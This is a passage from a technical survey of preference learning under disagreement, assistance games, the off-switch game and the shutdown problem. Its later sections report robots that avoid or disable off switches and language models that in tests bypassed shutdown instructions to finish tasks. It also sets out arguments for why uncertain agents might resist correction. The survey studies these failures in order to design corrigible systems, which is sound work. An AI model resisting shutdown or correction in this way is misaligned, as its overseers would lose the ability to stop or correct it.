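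Standard reward models scored contested pairs much like agreed ones. In one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings on a five-point scale, the rewards for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when the pair was strongly contested, and 0.86 when most annotators called it a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead of a combined label didn't fix this. Using a small reward gap to identify contested pairs worked no better than chance. AI judges also picked a winner in 74 per cent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones.

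A pooled Bradley-Terry model should give an evenly split pair a score gap near zero, so these models also can't tell from the text which pairs people will disagree about.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the first general account of what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms the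 students who need the grants.

They proved that when every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, the average chance of beating another response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of responses. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The result holds because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. Predicted wins rise with reward, so the response with the most wins gets the highest reward.

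The Borda count can favour a response that few people like much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one ranks first because it wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others. Because this margin is so small, a language model trained with a KL penalty would still produce all three lengths about equally often, whereas one trained without the penalty would produce only medium summaries.

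As with uneven attention, the ranking depends on which responses the developer compares. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

A better fitting method can't solve the problem using choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons with hidden context don't always determine even which option has the higher average utility. In the simplest case, half the people always choose A and half always choose B, and the data are identical whether A's supporters or B's supporters care more.

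### Learning the spread

They proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, using the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues later fitted to language models' preferences. Another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. The spread in these scores is meant to remain however much data the developer collects, unlike the spread in an ensemble's scores.

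They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model had no information about which criterion each annotator used. They then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher. The "cautious" version scores each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its score distribution instead of the mean.

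| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the choice rule used its spread. A cautious rule suits this dataset because a reply that is helpful by one standard and harmful by another is often one to avoid. It would be a bad fit for the admissions chatbot because students also disagree about grant information, so the rule could suppress that information even more than pooling does.

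The original method of learning a mean and variance was also weak at finding ordinary disagreements. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, when given one contested and one agreed pair, it identified the contested one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It picked the preferred reply only 53 per cent of the time. The researchers improved the method by training on ties and on whether each preference was slight or significant, and by allowing for annotators who judge similar replies alike. The improved model picked the preferred reply 66 per cent of the time, about as often as an ordinary reward model. It identified the contested pair 62 per cent of the time, which is still far from enough to rely on for individual replies.

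### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm from losing information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any permitted language model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method's model achieves half the average utility that was possible.

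Each person chooses *x* over *y* with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where κ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited people. If someone would choose the worst possible response over the best 1 per cent of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

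The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. With κ at 4.6, suppose 2.3 per cent of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. Each member of the minority cares 100 times as much as a member of the majority, but shifts the vote share only 43 times as much, because the logistic curve flattens as utility differences grow. At these group sizes, every pair of responses splits 50-50. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the data can't distinguish it from the rest.

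Many comparisons from the same person would remove the difficulty, since the frequency of each choice would reveal that person's utility gaps. A few comparisons per person aren't enough for most methods. With two or more, the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response.

Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF skips the reward and searches for a language model whose responses people prefer to those of any other permitted model at least half the time. The table gives the worst-case distortion for large κ.

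| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about κ and a multiple of κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| NLHF | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Limit for any method, one comparison per person | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, makes the exponential result much less alarming for RLHF. It traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model tends to produce. Without that mismatch, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to κ, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses, though the choices themselves still cause some loss.

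Response times might reduce it. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold but different drifts. They prove that weighting each choice by its speed then recovers the average preference, even from one anonymous choice per person. With the threshold at 1, a choice made in 0.1 units of time counts about nine times as much as one made in 0.5. In the 10-against-1 example, A's supporters would take 0.2 units on average to decide and B's would take 0.92. With enough people, the method would recover the average gap of 4.5.

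The method did well on simulated data and on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Language model replies are a harder case, since Kaufmann and colleagues found the times recorded in MultiPref no more useful than a random ranking.

### More than one reward

Average utility also doesn't show who loses. In the divided group, giving everyone A and giving everyone B produce the same average, and either choice fails half the people completely. A developer who knows something about each user can do better by giving different people different responses.

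*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) does this for groups that may overlap, such as parents and coffee experts. Its method keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. With one comparison per person, it approaches Gölz and colleagues' limit for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

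They tested it by simulating one choice per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. NLHF raised average satisfaction above random serving but left several groups worse off.

This approach requires the developer to name the groups in advance. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid this by learning several reward functions from anonymous comparisons. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer a short reply to a long one, reward functions with 70 per cent of the total weight should score the short reply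 higher. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. For example, the rankings of 25 randomly drawn annotators would typically match the population's shares to within 10 percentage points.

A developer trains a separate language model with each reward function. The developer can then show users answers from several models, let users choose a model, or pick one at random for each request.

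The reward functions needn't correspond to real groups. If half the annotators prefer short replies and half prefer formal ones, these may be the same people, or nobody may want both. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to match the share of annotators who hold each preference. Their method preserves disagreement that a single reward would hide, but it doesn't record how strongly people feel, so the indifferent group and the divided group would produce the same calibrated set.

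### The case for pooling

A developer often has to release one model for everyone, sometimes without knowing who will use it. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared standard may be better than personalisation for truth and safety, since a wrong dose is wrong even for a user who likes bold answers. They also argue that if there must be one policy, it should maximise average reward. Choices never reveal the zero of anyone's reward scale, so adding 100 to all of one type's rewards fits the data equally well. Doing so would not change which response has the highest average, but it would change which type counts as worst off, and so could change which response is selected by a rule that protects the worst off.

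This is an argument for averaging people's rewards, and pooling their choices doesn't produce that average. Averaging also requires a common unit. If each person's rewards are measured relative to the noise in their choices, people who choose erratically will seem to care less. A developer who needs a single policy can still use a separate learner to keep and update a representation of the disagreement.

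A stronger defence of pooling is that equal votes limit how much anyone can gain by exaggerating. Under a rule that adds up reported strengths, someone who prefers B by 1 can report 100 and outweigh a person who prefers A by 10. In a pooled comparison, the exaggerator can only choose B every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose theorem is the standard criticism of pooling, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

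But pooling only limits strategic answers, and the Borda count still rewards some of them, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out. A supporter of A can lower the score of A's closest rival by voting for poor responses over that rival. Under random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), the system follows the ranking of one randomly chosen person, so nobody gains by lying. But random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it would choose B half the time in the 10-against-1 case.

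How much protection a developer needs against exaggerated ratings depends on who supplies the data. Paid annotators who will never use the model have little reason to exaggerate, while organised users rating a public chatbot may have strong reasons to. Giving people equal votes also doesn't correct for their answering different questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons don't let annotators separate their own tastes from their view of the public good. For a model that everyone must share, a developer could ask about both and check whether people who want blunt answers for themselves also want them for everyone else.

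## Asking, waiting and deferring when values are uncertain

People can also answer questions while a system is working. Suppose the canteen's manager lets the assistant plan lunch and is willing to answer a question first. Serving the usual soup is worth 5 to her. Playing music is worth 10 if she likes the idea and 0 if she doesn't. Cooking with insects instead of meat is worth 100 if she welcomes it and −90 if she thinks it is cruel. The assistant assigns equal probability to her two possible reactions to the music, and does the same for the insects, so all three plans have a mean value of 5.

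The mean-reward theorem implies that the assistant has no reason to prefer one plan over another if it must choose without asking. If it asks about a new plan first, it can go ahead when the answer is good and otherwise serve the soup.

| Plan | Possible values | Mean | Average after asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 or 0 | 5 | (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Insects | 100 or −90 | 5 | (100 + 5)/2 = 52.5 | 47.5 |

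If a question is worth interrupting the manager for only when the gain exceeds 10, the assistant should ask about the insects but not about the music. An assistant that had stored only the three means of 5 would calculate a gain of zero for either question, so it would never ask one that took any of her time.

The decision to ask still maximises expected value. For a plan of uncertain value *U* and an alternative worth 5, the gain from asking is

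$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,5)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],5)$$

The first term requires the whole distribution because the assistant picks the better plan for each possible value before averaging. In the second term, it averages before picking. The assistant could instead store the gain from asking beside each mean, but that gain would go out of date as soon as the alternatives changed. If the soup were worth 60, for example, asking about the insects would gain 20 instead of 47.5.

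The same calculation shows which question to ask. In the original canteen example, finding out whether shrimp suffering counts would add 8.19, as much as full knowledge would, while finding out whether the diners' pleasure counts would add only 0.9. The manager may not be able to settle either question, though. She knows what she values, but her answer should change the assistant's confidence in a value only to the extent that she is a good judge of whether it counts.

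### Assistance games and the off switch

Researchers study this kind of asking with assistance games. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the standard version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but the robot doesn't initially know it. The human's behaviour is therefore evidence about what the robot should do.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used such a game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the person, and is unsure of *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. A rational person allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting beats the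 robot's best other option by

$$\Delta=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

The first term is how much better waiting is than switching off, since the person will allow good plans. The second is how much better waiting is than acting at once, since the person will stop bad ones. The insect plan is worth either 95 more or 95 less than the soup, so both terms are 0.5 × 95 = 47.5, the same gain as before.

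If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot becomes certain that the plan is good, waiting gains nothing, so even a small drawback to waiting is a reason not to wait.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the robot is confident to degree *p* that a plan is worth 95 more than the safe option rather than 95 less, with *p* at least 0.5, and the person judges correctly with probability *q*. Deferring to the person saves 95 when the plan is bad and the person notices. It loses 95 when the plan is good and the person wrongly stops it. The gain over acting at once is therefore

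$$95\,\big[(1-p)\,q-p\,(1-q)\big]=95\,(q-p)$$

So the robot should defer only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot's best guess. At *q* = 0.9, deferring gains 38 if *p* is 0.5 and loses 4.75 if *p* is 0.95. Raising the stakes in this example would make the gain or loss larger but wouldn't change whether the robot should defer.

An agent may do better to act on one plan and defer on another, even when both have the same mean value. A plan that is certainly worth 95 has the same mean as a plan with a 55 per cent chance of being worth 950 and a 45 per cent chance of being worth −950. Compared with acting without deferring, deferring to a person who is right nine times in ten lowers the expected value by 9.5 for the certain plan and raises it by 332.5 for the uncertain one.

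Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′ is how quickly the person's probability of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, π′ would be zero and the robot could only lose value by waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

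In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait, and so easier to control, but less useful. This loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, if the assistant has seen the soup go bad and can't tell the manager, it may expect her to wrongly stop it from throwing the soup away. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but the paper finds that limited communication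 can make the robot defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain system might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. The system also has to know how reliable the person is, *q*. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, behaviour alone can't determine *q*, so an estimate of it is partly the designer's choice.

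Assistance games can at least scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that gave effective help in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. This result is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while very unsure what a person wants, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

### Rewards in unfamiliar places

A robot also needs to be unsure about the right things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines the risk that a robot will take a designer's written reward literally. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought about and her reward doesn't penalise.

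Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume she was likely to write a reward if it led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. With $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote and $w^*$ for the weights she really holds,

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi_{\tilde w}\big]\Big)$$

The vector φ(ξ) gives the amount of each terrain on a route ξ, $\pi_{\tilde w}$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps, and λ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. No training route crosses lava, so the amount of lava is always zero and lava's true weight drops out of the formula. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and as unsure about lava as it was before it saw Alice's reward.

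Suppose a shortcut through lava saves time worth 2 points, and the robot thinks lava's weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The mean weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the mean takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst weight it considers plausible. The shortcut is then worth −8, so the robot goes around the lava.

In simple simulated maps, this approach reliably avoided lava when the robot could recognise it as a separate terrain, and it also worked when the robot had only raw sensor measurements and no label for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the reward from routes planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted those routes and to estimate its uncertainty about that reward.

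A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a large pot of gold. Asking lets it avoid only the bad ones. In the shortcut example, a robot that could ask Alice about the new terrain would go round if the weight was −10 and cross otherwise, for an average value of 4.67. Crossing without asking averages 2, and always going round is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work if none of the rewards the robot considers is close to what the designer wants.

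### When there is nothing left to learn

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty is that the uncertainty runs out. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. A robot that defers because people know more than it does about its goal also has a reason to learn what they know. Once it has learned all it can, *p* exceeds *q* and it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn about the goal, it might disable the switch before then, learn from those, and decide for itself.

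Defenders are right that if the robot has learned people's values correctly, deferring would only add people's mistakes, but people mainly want an off switch in case it hasn't. *The Veto Variable* recounts Ryan Carey's argument that a robot with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. If the assistant's prior gives zero probability to the possibility that shrimp suffering matters, no evidence can raise that probability. When the manager reaches for the switch to save the shrimp, the assistant will conclude that she has made a mistake.

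Another reply is that a broad prior would preserve some doubt, and new situations would create more, as lava did for Alice's robot. This helps as long as the robot considers some possibility close to the truth. Defenders can also point out that any system that acts on learned values will do harm if it learns the wrong ones, so the problem isn't specific to uncertainty. Critics answer that they wanted deference as a safeguard against exactly that failure, and they are right that uncertainty doesn't provide one. Uncertainty gives a robot good reasons to ask while it is learning, but those reasons are strongest when its doubts are accurate, which is when people least need protection from the robot.

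### Unsure which is better, or neither better

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. Uncertainty here means the robot has a probability distribution over a person's utilities instead of a single estimate. Preferences are incomplete if a person can face two options without preferring either or finding them equally good. Utilities are non-Archimedean if some consideration outweighs any amount of another. On an ordinary scale, by contrast, enough cents always add up to more than any given number of dollars.

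Their case for uncertainty adds learning to the off-switch game. The person first sends the robot a list of choices, and the robot estimates the person's utilities from it. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept even a rough distribution over the possible utilities sometimes deferred, and a better approximation made little difference. The simulated people had utilities of the general kind the robots expected, so the result doesn't answer Carey's objection.

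Benavoli and colleagues also show that if asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the person is perfectly rational. A robot can also ask too much. In one strategy they consider, the robot suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept, which leads to many rounds of messages. They call this strategy "corporate" because companies that charge per use earn more from it.

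A person who cares about several things may have incomplete preferences. Suppose the manager scores menus for pleasure and for animal welfare. Menu A gets 8 and 2, menu B gets 3 and 7, and menu C gets 6 and 1. A beats C on both counts. She may have no preference between A and B, because she has no fixed rate for trading pleasure against welfare.

If a developer makes her choose anyway, she has to improvise a rate. Say the weight she puts on pleasure averages 0.6 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest goes on welfare. She will always choose A over C. She will choose A over B whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84 per cent of the time. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the apparent noise in a comparison is proportional to

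$$\big|(\nu_1(x)-\nu_1(y))-(\nu_2(x)-\nu_2(y))\big|$$

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the two scores. This is 10 for A and B but only 1 for A and C. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will read her changes of mind as errors, and will trust her least where her values conflict. If it is also certain of its estimate, it won't defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't choose.

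That answer could mean at least three things: the menus are too similar for her to tell apart, she is unsure which is better, or neither is better. If the menus are exactly equal, a slightly better dessert would decide the choice. It would also decide the choice if she is unsure and the expected values are equal, but finding out more could be worth much more than the dessert. If neither menu is better, a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. Raising A's scores to 8.5 and 2.5 makes it better than it was, but it still scores lower than B on welfare. More information doesn't help either, because she already knows both scores. When someone declines to choose, a developer could ask whether a small improvement or more information would settle the choice.

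Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* uses population ethics to argue that important decisions shouldn't rest on a complete ranking of outcomes. Philosophers have shown that some attractive principles for comparing populations can't all hold at once. One such principle is that a huge population with lives barely worth living shouldn't count as better than a smaller, very happy one. Together, the principles require population B to be better than A, C to be better than B, and so on until A is better than the last, so any complete ranking has to violate at least one principle.

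Eckersley's first remedy is to leave at least two comparisons open. If only one were open, the others would together determine it. The other remedy is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that A is better than B. In a cycle of three steps, every possible ranking contradicts at least one step, so the probabilities of contradicting each step add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, that minimum is 1/*n*, however the system is trained.

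A system with probabilities can take the act most likely to be best if its lead in probability is large enough, and otherwise ask. But this rule ignores importance, so it is no better a guide to when to ask than means are. In the canteen, pleasing the diners has a probability of about 0.82 of being the better choice, and sparing the shrimp has a probability of 0.09. If the required lead were 0.5, the assistant wouldn't ask about the shrimp, although asking is worth 8.19. It would ask about the music, where the gain is only 2.5.

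Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved this, and Garber and colleagues' result suggests that uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough.

Some philosophers think that in many conflicts between values, there are no correct weights to be uncertain about. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that learned rewards are suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale, and suggest representing other values with several numbers or with intervals.

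The drawback of an incomplete ranking is that it can leave a system undecided. Spizzirri points out that the system still has to act, and can do so only by applying some weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that for a rational person who may decline to choose, no other action is clearly better than deferring. But deferring may not be clearly better than the other actions either, and in such cases their robot does nothing. If the canteen has to serve lunch at noon, doing nothing is also a choice. The manager can decide between A and B, but her decision wouldn't reveal a fact the assistant had missed. The assistant should ask her because the choice is hers to make, and the formula for the value of asking doesn't measure that.

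### A priority that no amount of work outweighs

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

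Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put instructions meant to take precedence, so telling a model that an instruction has priority evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will prioritize it.

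Suppose a designer instead rewards the assistant for the value of its work plus a bonus γ for obeying the manager about shutting down. If γ is 10 and each task is worth 3, the assistant will shut down when three tasks remain, since they are worth only 9. With four tasks left, it will ignore the command, since the work is worth 12. A designer who doesn't know how many tasks there will be can't choose a safe finite γ. An infinite γ fails too, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the assistant could no longer tell good work from bad.

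Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The assistant compares the options' first numbers, and compares their second numbers only if the first are equal.

| Manager's command | Assistant shuts down | Assistant keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | (1, value of work) | (0, value of work) |
| Keep running | (0, value of work) | (1, value of work) |

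After a command to shut down, (1, 0) ranks above (0, 12) and would rank above (0, 12 million). After a command to keep running, the assistant has no reason to cause a shutdown and chooses between tasks by their value as usual.

Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a developer could learn the upper layer from preference data. If the data don't include the command, a model learns whichever outcome people preferred more often. An assistant trained mostly on cases where people wanted a shutdown will try to cause one, and an assistant trained mostly on the opposite cases will resist shutdown. Even if the data include the command, they would need enough examples to show that the right response depends on the command and not on the task. Also, any finite set of choices that fits an absolute priority fits a very large finite bonus too. They therefore recommend building in the upper layer and learning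 only the value of the work.

They don't quite show that safety requires such a utility. If the assistant gave each task two-thirds the weight of the one before, tasks worth 3 each could never add up to more than 9, so a bonus of 10 would always be enough. Their design also weakens their first requirement, since an assistant with the upper layer obeys the shutdown command even if it is certain about everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly includes a separate reward for keeping the off switch working, which makes an assistant wait in cases where maximizing expected reward alone would not. It also proves that an assistant can defer to people without benefiting them, and the reverse.

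An upper layer works well when its comparisons usually end in exact ties, because the lower layers count only when the upper layer is tied. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the manager makes no errors about shutdown commands, so noise affects only the value of the work. They accept that vaguer priorities are harder to handle. If "do not kill" is in the top layer, an assistant might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive has some chance of killing someone. If it had to choose between two routes, it would take the safer one, even if the difference in risk was one in a billion and the safer route took far longer. A designer could tell it to treat any risk below one in a million as zero. The value of the coffee would then count again, but over a million trips at just under that risk, the assistant would kill about one person on average without the top layer affecting any decision.
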